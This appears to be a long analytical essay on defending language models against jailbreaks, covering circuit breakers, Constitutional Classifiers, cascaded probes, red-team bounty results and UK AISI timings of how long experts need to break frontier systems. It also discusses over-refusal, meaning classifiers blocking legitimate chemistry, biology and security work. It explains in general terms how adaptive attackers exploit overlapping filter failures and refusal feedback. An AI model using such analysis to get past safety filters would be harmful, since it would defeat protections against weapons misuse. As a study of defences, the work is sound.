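Circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks by roughly a factor of eight on Mistral and ten on Llama, with almost no loss of usefulness. The training did not include any of these attacks, so the results are evidence against the view that training protects only against the attacks in $A$.

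### What later tests of these methods found

The first challenge came within weeks, when *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for attackers with access to the model's internals. This result is more relevant to open-weight models than to closed ones, and Schwinn acknowledged that it might not carry over easily to more realistic attacks on language models. Zou and colleagues had described attacks of this type as unrealistically strong.

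In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat window. They report success rates above 70% against defences whose developers had reported rates below 10%. Against Cygnet, one of the four defended models, the red team succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests. The original Cygnet paper had reported a 7.9% success rate in one test that required access to the model's internals, and no successes in its other tests.

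Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against circuit breakers, 16.5 against Cygnet and 17.3 against latent adversarial training. Each person had at most half an hour per request, which keeps these averages low because slower attacks counted as failures. Even so, a skilled person can usually defeat these defenses within half an hour, which fits the interim report's phrase "low to moderate effort" fairly well.

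Li and colleagues also attacked a model after unlearning had suppressed its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The red teamers had no technical training in the subject and found half an hour too short, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red team recovered some of the knowledge, but succeeded less often than on the other requests. An attacker who doesn't understand the subject may struggle to get a useful answer or to recognise one, which gives defenders some protection against amateurs.

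The broadest test came in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues bypassed all twelve published defences they examined. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 100% of the time against circuit breakers. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the view that attackers keep the advantage over safety training. But the researchers deliberately gave themselves a large amount of computing power, and they say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show only that these defences lack worst-case robustness.

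The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree partly about what a defence is for. A method that only delays a determined attacker is of little use to someone who wants a guarantee that a model will never help with a weapon, but it may be useful to someone who wants to stop most people from trying or give a company time to notice those who do. In 2024, however, the delay was short for models that relied on these methods alone.

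### Newer methods and the models of 2026

Researchers have kept improving methods that act on models' internal states. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a form of latent adversarial training that does not need a specific harmful answer as a target, and reports that it makes models substantially more robust without excessive refusals. This could help with the coverage problem, since developers would not have to predict what a jailbroken model would write.

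*AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which of a model's attention heads to adjust and by how much. These components determine which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. When trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, the method rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. This suggests that training can protect a model against attacks it has not seen.

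The drawback was an over-refusal rate of 10.32%, although the model still answered 98.52% of harmless requests in a separate set. The results also cover known families of attack. Circuit breakers did well against known attacks too in 2024, before people set out to defeat them, so testing *AttentionSwitch* against an attacker who has studied it will be more informative.

Scale is another possible answer. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found adversarial training works better on larger models, at least when they act as classifiers, though attacks on them were still easy to find. Size alone does not seem to help much. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models and found that the larger ones were not reliably more robust. Its ranking of the models also depended on how it measured success, so any such ranking calls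 for caution.

Developers can also train a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Shah and colleagues briefly mention this as a way to use extra computation to follow a policy more closely. It is a promising response to mismatched generalisation, because a model that works out what a disguised request means could check that meaning against the rules. Its ability to understand the disguise would help it refuse, which is close to the parity that Wei and colleagues wanted. But the model also learns this reasoning in training, and an attacker could try to mislead it.

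*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to put 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises, which had often worked in 2023, almost never succeeded.

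Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. The study concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", and that newer versions are not always more robust. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula for adversarial training. Developers had covered the disguises they knew about, but a new search could still find inputs they had not covered.

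Other models have not made the same progress. In the comparison of seven models, disguised requests were the most successful type of attack and worked at least some of the time on every model. Anthropic's results may therefore reflect unusually thorough training, but external testing cannot separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the model.

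## The case that layered classifiers make attacks costly

A jailbreak that defeats a model's safety training may still gain the attacker nothing, because the company can also check the model's inputs and outputs. Supporters of layered defence mostly accept that a determined attacker will sometimes get a model to comply, but they point out that the attacker must then get the answer past other checks, do the same for every further question, and avoid the company's attention while working out what succeeds.

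On this view, a safeguard should be judged by how hard it is to beat, much as safes are. No safe on the market is impossible to open, but a good one holds out against an expert with tools long enough for an alarm to bring the police. Similarly, a system could lack worst-case robustness, like the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed, and still stop most attackers.

The argument is most persuasive for chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a chatbot would significantly help an amateur with such a weapon only if its answers were reliable, detailed and available for nearly every step of the project. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore focused on universal jailbreaks rather than trying to prevent every harmful answer.

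### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The method starts with a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written list of rules describing the kinds of content the system should allow and the kinds it should block. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is listed as harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

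A classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless text, so developers generate them with a language model that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. The model writes requests covering every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developers also add ordinary requests written by contractors, so that the classifiers learn not to block them.

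Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier blocks harmful requests and blocks attempts to make the model disguise its answer. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can stop it midway.

To do this, the output classifier has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole will be harmful. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises:

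$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell\big(y,\;p(t_{1:k})\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{text}}$$

Here $t_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of an answer $T$ tokens long, and $p(t_{1:k})$ is the classifier's estimate, from those tokens, of the probability that the full answer is harmful. The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-word prediction loss, which preserves the classifier's general language ability.

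Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the classifier's estimate stays below 0.1 for the first 60 tokens of an answer and then jumps to 0.7. The user sees only the opening. The system cannot take back words it has already shown, so during training the researchers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest one so far. This teaches the classifier to give a high score only when the evidence is strong, because one high score ends the answer.

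The output classifier can flag a long harmful answer at any of hundreds of points, and the attacker has to avoid detection at every one. Developers can also respond to a new threat by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and 183 took an active part over two months. Each tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best participant's reports together answered six questions.

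Sharma and colleagues report more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, which is near the bottom of their estimated range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours. They based these estimates on usage logs and adjusted them to match the hours that participants reported, which they say may make them too high.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. One report also appeared to answer everything, because a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably did not count this against the classifiers, but the leaked text would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

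The small increases in computing power and refusals that people often quote alongside those hours come from a later version, which had smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone. Anthropic reports that the new classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

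The tests included kinds of attack absent from the classifiers' training, which makes the result more impressive than a high score on familiar jailbreaks. But a program generated the attacks, and nobody adapted them to the new version's weaknesses. The paper therefore shows that one system withstood human attackers and that another was practical to run, but it doesn't show both for the same system.

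A public challenge in February 2025 partly closed this gap. Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week with eight forbidden questions, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same totals, but HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the challenge, so this is not an independent check.

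About 1% of the participants got through, which may overstate how easy it was. Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question, so the total may leave out people who didn't. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

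Still, the system failed within a week of opening to the public, even though thousands of hours of testing had seemed to support it. Everyone else could use one person's universal jailbreak if that person shared it, so the hours that the other 338 people spent without success offer little reassurance.

### Whether partial jailbreaks matter

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed that Anthropic's target was a jailbreak that worked on all the questions. He thought that one that worked on only some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. A company that counts only complete successes could report that nobody had broken its system even if several people had obtained harmful answers.

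Sharma and colleagues give a reason to care mainly about complete successes. They treat a weapons project as a series of $N$ steps and suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, since their most successful participant got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is then $0.6^N$, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty.

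The researchers call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the defence's strength. It treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, but a real attacker could look up some answers elsewhere and retry failed steps. Still, it explains why a partial jailbreak is less alarming than it sounds when an attacker needs help with a long project. The same reasoning applies much less when a single answer, such as a working piece of malicious code, could do the damage.

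### The arithmetic of layers

The 2025 paper measured what each layer contributed on a sample of requests from the red-teaming programme, and nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. Without safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the requests. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had reworded many of the questions until even a full answer would not have been harmful.

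Multiplying the miss rates of each layer can make a system look far more secure than it is. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, the combined system misses 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks fool all three.

Most real systems presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that for a share $s$ of attacks the three filters always agree, and that for the rest they fail independently. If each filter misses a share $m$ of attacks, the share that gets past all three is:

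$$s\,m+(1-s)\,m^3$$

| Share of attacks on which the filters always agree | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the filters give the same verdict on just 5% of attacks, about six times as many attacks get through as would if the filters were fully independent.

An adaptive attacker makes the overlap larger. The 10% miss rate is an average over some collection of attacks, but attackers do not choose from that collection at random. They drop the attacks that a filter stops and build on those that get past it, until the ones they have left get past every filter, and they need only one. The average miss rate may not predict how the system performs against those attacks.

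Feedback helps the attacker too. With independent filters, it would take about 1,000 random attempts to find one that gets past all three. If an attacker can tell which filter stopped an attempt and can work on each filter separately, ten attempts per filter may be enough, or thirty in total. Three filters would then be only three times as hard to beat as one, instead of a hundred times. A company can reduce this problem by giving the same refusal whichever filter blocks the attempt.

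Account monitoring can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 2% for someone who loses their account after 20. People can open new accounts, but this takes time and may expose them. Account monitoring may therefore be more useful than another filter of the same kind, even though it doesn't block individual answers.

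### Constitutional Classifiers++

By early 2026, Anthropic had a replacement, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper first reports further attacks on the older design, in which red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours, by their own account. The older classifiers examined requests and answers separately, so they could miss exchanges that look harmful only when the two are read together.

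Two attacks that got past the classifiers also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who disguises everything may therefore get a less capable assistant. But the gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find attacks that do less damage to the answers.

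The first change was a classifier that checks the answer in the context of the request. Finding a universal jailbreak against this version took 100 hours, but the version cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

A cascade then reduced the cost. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small one costs roughly a third as much to run and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade costs about 43% (33% + 10%) as much as running the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

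In a cascade, an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one, whereas any one of the three filters above can block an attack. The table shows the difference for two filters that fail independently, each missing 10% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 1.99% |
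| Both must flag before the system blocks | 19% | 0.01% |

A cascade saves money and avoids false refusals, but it adds another way for an attack to go undetected. The researchers addressed this by making the small classifier oversensitive, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. Its false alarms matter little because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

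The last change replaced the small classifier with a detector inside the main model, known as a linear probe. As the model writes, it already computes activations, and the probe turns them into a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word does not look like an attack. The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

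In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
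|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. The paper reports a fortyfold reduction relative to the compute-heavy classifier in the second row. Compared with the older pair, the final system uses about 29 times less compute. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1%. The objection that layered defence takes too much compute had some force in 2025 but has little against a system like this.

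The false refusal rate improved less than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but when they rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, its rate was only 0.073%. The cascade without the probe had a slightly lower rate than the final system.

The evidence on robustness is also less certain than the ranking implies. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the result could be partly luck. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, and the systems guarded different models.

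The paper gives better evidence that the designers considered how much the layers' mistakes overlap. They measured how closely the detectors' scores agreed on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A detector that works from the model's internal states seems to make different mistakes from one that reads the text.

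This does not make their errors independent. Both detectors learned from the same synthetic examples, and another Anthropic classifier supplied the probe's training labels, so both could miss anything the rules fail to cover. The exchanges were recordings, so nobody was trying to fool both detectors at once. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Government teams have measured how long similar work takes on later systems.

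### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI documents from 2025, describe a fast classifier that detects whether an exchange concerns biology, followed by a more compute-intensive check for dangerous content that runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs that an exchange is harmful.

Screening by subject probably makes the first stage harder to fool, because an attacker would have to hide the topic as well as the purpose. It also sends harmless requests, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage. This is practical as long as biology is a small part of the traffic, but the second stage must still tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

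OpenAI's listed safeguards for GPT-6 Astra are trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection, which looks for misuse outside the live conversation. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect misuse in cybersecurity, and used automated red-teaming to cover more universal jailbreaks. For Astra, it worked more on the model's own refusals and on following a user's purpose across several conversations, which could help against people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

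In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. If classifiers around the model missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent of the model's, the share getting past both would fall from 4.1% to 0.85%. OpenAI chose the attacks and ran the tests, so its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's.

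OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks over longer tasks, based on internal and external testing. OpenAI trained the model to respond more strictly to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This shifts false refusals from other users toward suspicious accounts, to the extent that OpenAI can tell the two apart.

### What false refusals cost

Even with a refusal rate of 0.05%, most of the requests a system blocks can be harmless, because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is harmless. Suppose that one request in 100,000 comes from someone seeking help with a weapon. A system that blocks 0.05% of traffic will block 50 of those 100,000 requests, and at most one of the 50 will be the request for help with a weapon.

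The other 49 customers are more likely than most to be asking about chemistry, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. Covering more subjects also increases wrongful refusals. When they applied their improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

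Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

Rob Patro, a genomics software developer, was one of the people affected. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, his widely used program for analysing RNA data, in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He had already ported several other programs with Opus models, so the classifier kept him from using Fable 5 for work that the older models did routinely.

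Professional testers had similar trouble. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On one programming benchmark, Opus 4.8 received every task. Anthropic itself reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers detected them so effectively. Customers doing legitimate security work got little of the improvement they had paid for.

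Anthropic then reduced the burden in stages. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, according to its system card, though its cybersecurity classifiers still blocked some harmless work to leave a wider margin of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin as temporary.

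Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic said the model's safeguards were as strong as its predecessor's. If so, the classifiers had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A company could also reduce refusals by raising the threshold for blocking, but that would let more attacks through. Determining which happened would require attack success rates for both versions under the same test.

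Developers can avoid some false refusals without changing a classifier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in those fields. This helps established laboratories more than students or independent developers, and makes Anthropic responsible for deciding whom to trust.

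### Attacks and tests from outside

Most of the figures above come from the companies that built the defences, though many of the red-teamers they paid were outsiders. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker whom Anthropic had not recruited claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes, because an answer on a forbidden subject may contain nothing dangerous, and publishing the full answer to prove that it is dangerous could do harm.

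The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, and Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not check every user's citizenship. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique prompted the controls, and that Fable 5 returned about three weeks after its launch with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

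Supporters of layered defence can fairly point to how quickly Anthropic added a new layer without retraining the model. But the 99% figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about, so we can infer as little from it about the next technique as we could from adversarial training on an old attack.

The broadest outside test took place two weeks later. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although some other companies' models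 failed often.

This supports the companies' claim that their defences stop more than the attacks they were trained on, since the researchers adapted public methods into new forms instead of copying them. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters for inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that one layer can catch what another misses. They deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Those attacks are the most likely to fool every layer, and measuring the defence against them requires giving skilled people time to search for an input that works.

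## How long experts now need to break frontier systems

The red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading AI systems with their developers' cooperation and times how long it takes to find a working jailbreak. If the team needs more time than it used to, and has not become worse at the job, jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least for people with the same skills.

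### The May 2024 tests

Jailbreaks took little time when AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour, and it gave jailbreak results for four.

The researchers prepared one fairly basic attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on held-out questions. The questions came from a public collection of harmful requests and a private set. They had no special access and used the standard developer API.

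Without an attack, most models refused most requests, though one complied with up to 28% of the private set. With the attack and five attempts per question, every model complied at least once for almost every question. When the researchers applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects, they found no substantial drop in accuracy. They concluded that all the models were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks".

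This agrees well with the "low to moderate effort" in the interim report, published the same month. But AISI measured how often the models complied and did not publish how long its staff spent on the attacks. Its questions also covered many kinds of harm. The 2024 tests are good evidence that jailbreaking was easy then, but they don't include a time in hours to compare with later results.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

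Figures for how long experts need to break frontier systems became public in December 2025. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated 1 December, Davies (2025) described how long AISI's safeguards team had needed to break several systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems, gives a fuller account. The UK government's factsheet on that report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), is dated 18 December. All of this came too late for the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

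The best-known result compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and over seven hours on the second, a difference AISI describes as roughly 40-fold.

AISI does not name the two systems or the companies behind them, so readers cannot tell whether one company greatly improved its product in six months or the second system came from a company that had always taken more care.

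The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time experts need to break frontier systems increased from minutes to several hours "between model generations", which suggests a change across the whole industry. AISI's own short summary says that expert time is increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests". The comparison covered two systems and one kind of harm, so it could support only this narrower claim.

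The two times also measure different kinds of work. The experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore excludes the time the original inventor spent developing the attack. If that took three hours, the time needed to discover an attack would have risen from about three hours to seven, a little over twofold.

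However, 10 minutes is the right figure for someone who only wanted to misuse the first system, because they could have looked up the same attack. The second company had apparently blocked the well-known attacks, but if somebody published a working jailbreak for its system, the next person might again need only minutes.

### What the clock measures

The experts in these tests are unusually skilled. Davies describes looking for new attacks as the team's day-to-day work, which it had done for two years with most of the leading companies. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but does not estimate how much longer.

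The reported time is how long the team takes to develop a universal jailbreak, not the time to a first harmful response. AISI reports that, in general, models under the universal jailbreaks it has found answer with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This standard is demanding because an attack that gets past the filters but garbles the answer would fail it.

For the 40-fold comparison, AISI describes the end point slightly differently, as a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. It cautions that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The seven hours cover only the time it took to make a system answer, and anyone trying to build a weapon would still have most of the work to do.

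Testers' access matters as much as their skill. AISI tests the systems through a developer interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. For tests of GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI gave the institute much more access. Testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

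A criminal would have none of this information, and OpenAI can restrict or ban users who repeatedly set off its monitors. An equally skilled criminal would therefore probably need longer than AISI's experts did. But criminals have no fixed testing period, and many can try at once.

Expert time also leaves out most of the work that computers do. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100s, which is about 80 years on one chip. An expert who starts a program in the evening and reads the results the next morning could be counted as spending one hour or thirteen. As more of the searching becomes automated, expert hours could fall even if the total effort an attack requires does not.

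Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

### Timings from 2026

The newer timings come from OpenAI's system cards and concern cyberattacks rather than biology. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI's experts had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

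AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to the findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

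| Reported | System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes | The attack was already public |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | The experts invented the attack |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | AISI could not verify the later fixes |
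| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | Testers could see inside the safeguards |

Expert time may have kept rising for some subjects after 2025, even though the six hours for GPT-5.5 is slightly less than the time in the second row. Biology was one of the most heavily defended subjects, and Davies said in 2025 that a model which took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies did not name the model or the other kinds of harm. If cyber misuse was among them, six hours could be a large increase for that subject.

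The attacks on the 2026 models also had to work throughout a long task. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one would get worse results at a much higher cost. A jailbreak that holds up over a whole task is presumably harder to find than one that gets answers to a list of questions, so six hours in 2026 may represent stronger safeguards than six hours in 2025. The GPT-5.6 result also looks worse for OpenAI than it would have under ordinary conditions, because the testers could see the classifiers.

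No comparable figure exists yet for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with it in September, mentions tests against the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and new automated attacks, but gives no figure for expert hours. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so the effort needed to jailbreak it matters more than it did for earlier models.

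### How much a few timings can show

A single search can be lucky or unlucky. A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of searching, and the average time is $\mu$ hours, then the chance of finding one within $t$ hours is:

$$P(t)=1-e^{-t/\mu}$$

Based on one seven-hour search, the 95% confidence interval for $\mu$ runs from about 1.9 to about 276 hours. Even 1.9 hours is 11 times as long as 10 minutes, so the second system was almost certainly harder for these experts to break than the first. But the true ratio could be between 11 and over 1,600, so two timings are too few to support a figure as precise as "40-fold".

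The model is crude. Experts build on partial successes, so their chances probably improve as they search, which would make search times less variable than the formula implies. More searches would help a great deal, particularly if separate teams attacked the same system without sharing findings.

But most of the public timings for attacks on named or leading systems come from this one team, and other teams have reported quite different numbers. Cunningham and colleagues reported that universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours against Anthropic's older classifiers and 100 hours against an improved version. Anthropic's red-teamers had different questions and a different standard of success, so nobody can say how much of the gap between seven hours and 100 is due to the safeguards.

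The team's own progress also makes the comparison harder. Davies says AISI's attackers have come up with more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have improved. OpenAI works with the same outside red-teamers over many launches because they learn how its safeguards work and build up techniques. A team timed on GPT-5.6 may therefore have started with a good idea of what had nearly worked on GPT-5.5.

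This learning makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. If a team becomes twice as fast while a system becomes twice as hard to break, the recorded time stays the same. The time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours even though the team had another six months of practice, so the safeguards improved more than those figures suggest. For the same reason, the lack of any clear increase since then is only weak evidence that safeguards have stopped improving. AISI could estimate its own progress by attacking an old system again with the system's original safeguards in place, but it reports no such check with these timings.

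For a company, though, the learning is part of the threat, because criminals can also get better with practice and read what researchers publish.

### When nobody finds a jailbreak

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so each of its searches gives a measured time to jailbreak. Other tests have ended without finding one, and those results are easy to misread. Under the formula above, if nobody finds a jailbreak in $T$ hours, then with 95% confidence the average time needed is at least about $T/3$.

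Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the company's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that finding one would take 580 hours or more on average. This is encouraging, but the estimate applies only to similar testers using similar methods. Someone with a better method might succeed within hours. Entrants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge got past its classifiers within a week.

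*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July post from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The researchers ran the same search on four leading models. Two broke for under $300 each, and the other two withstood the search. Because the procedure is the same for every model, a difference in cost is more likely to reflect the safeguards than the tester's talent, experience or mood.

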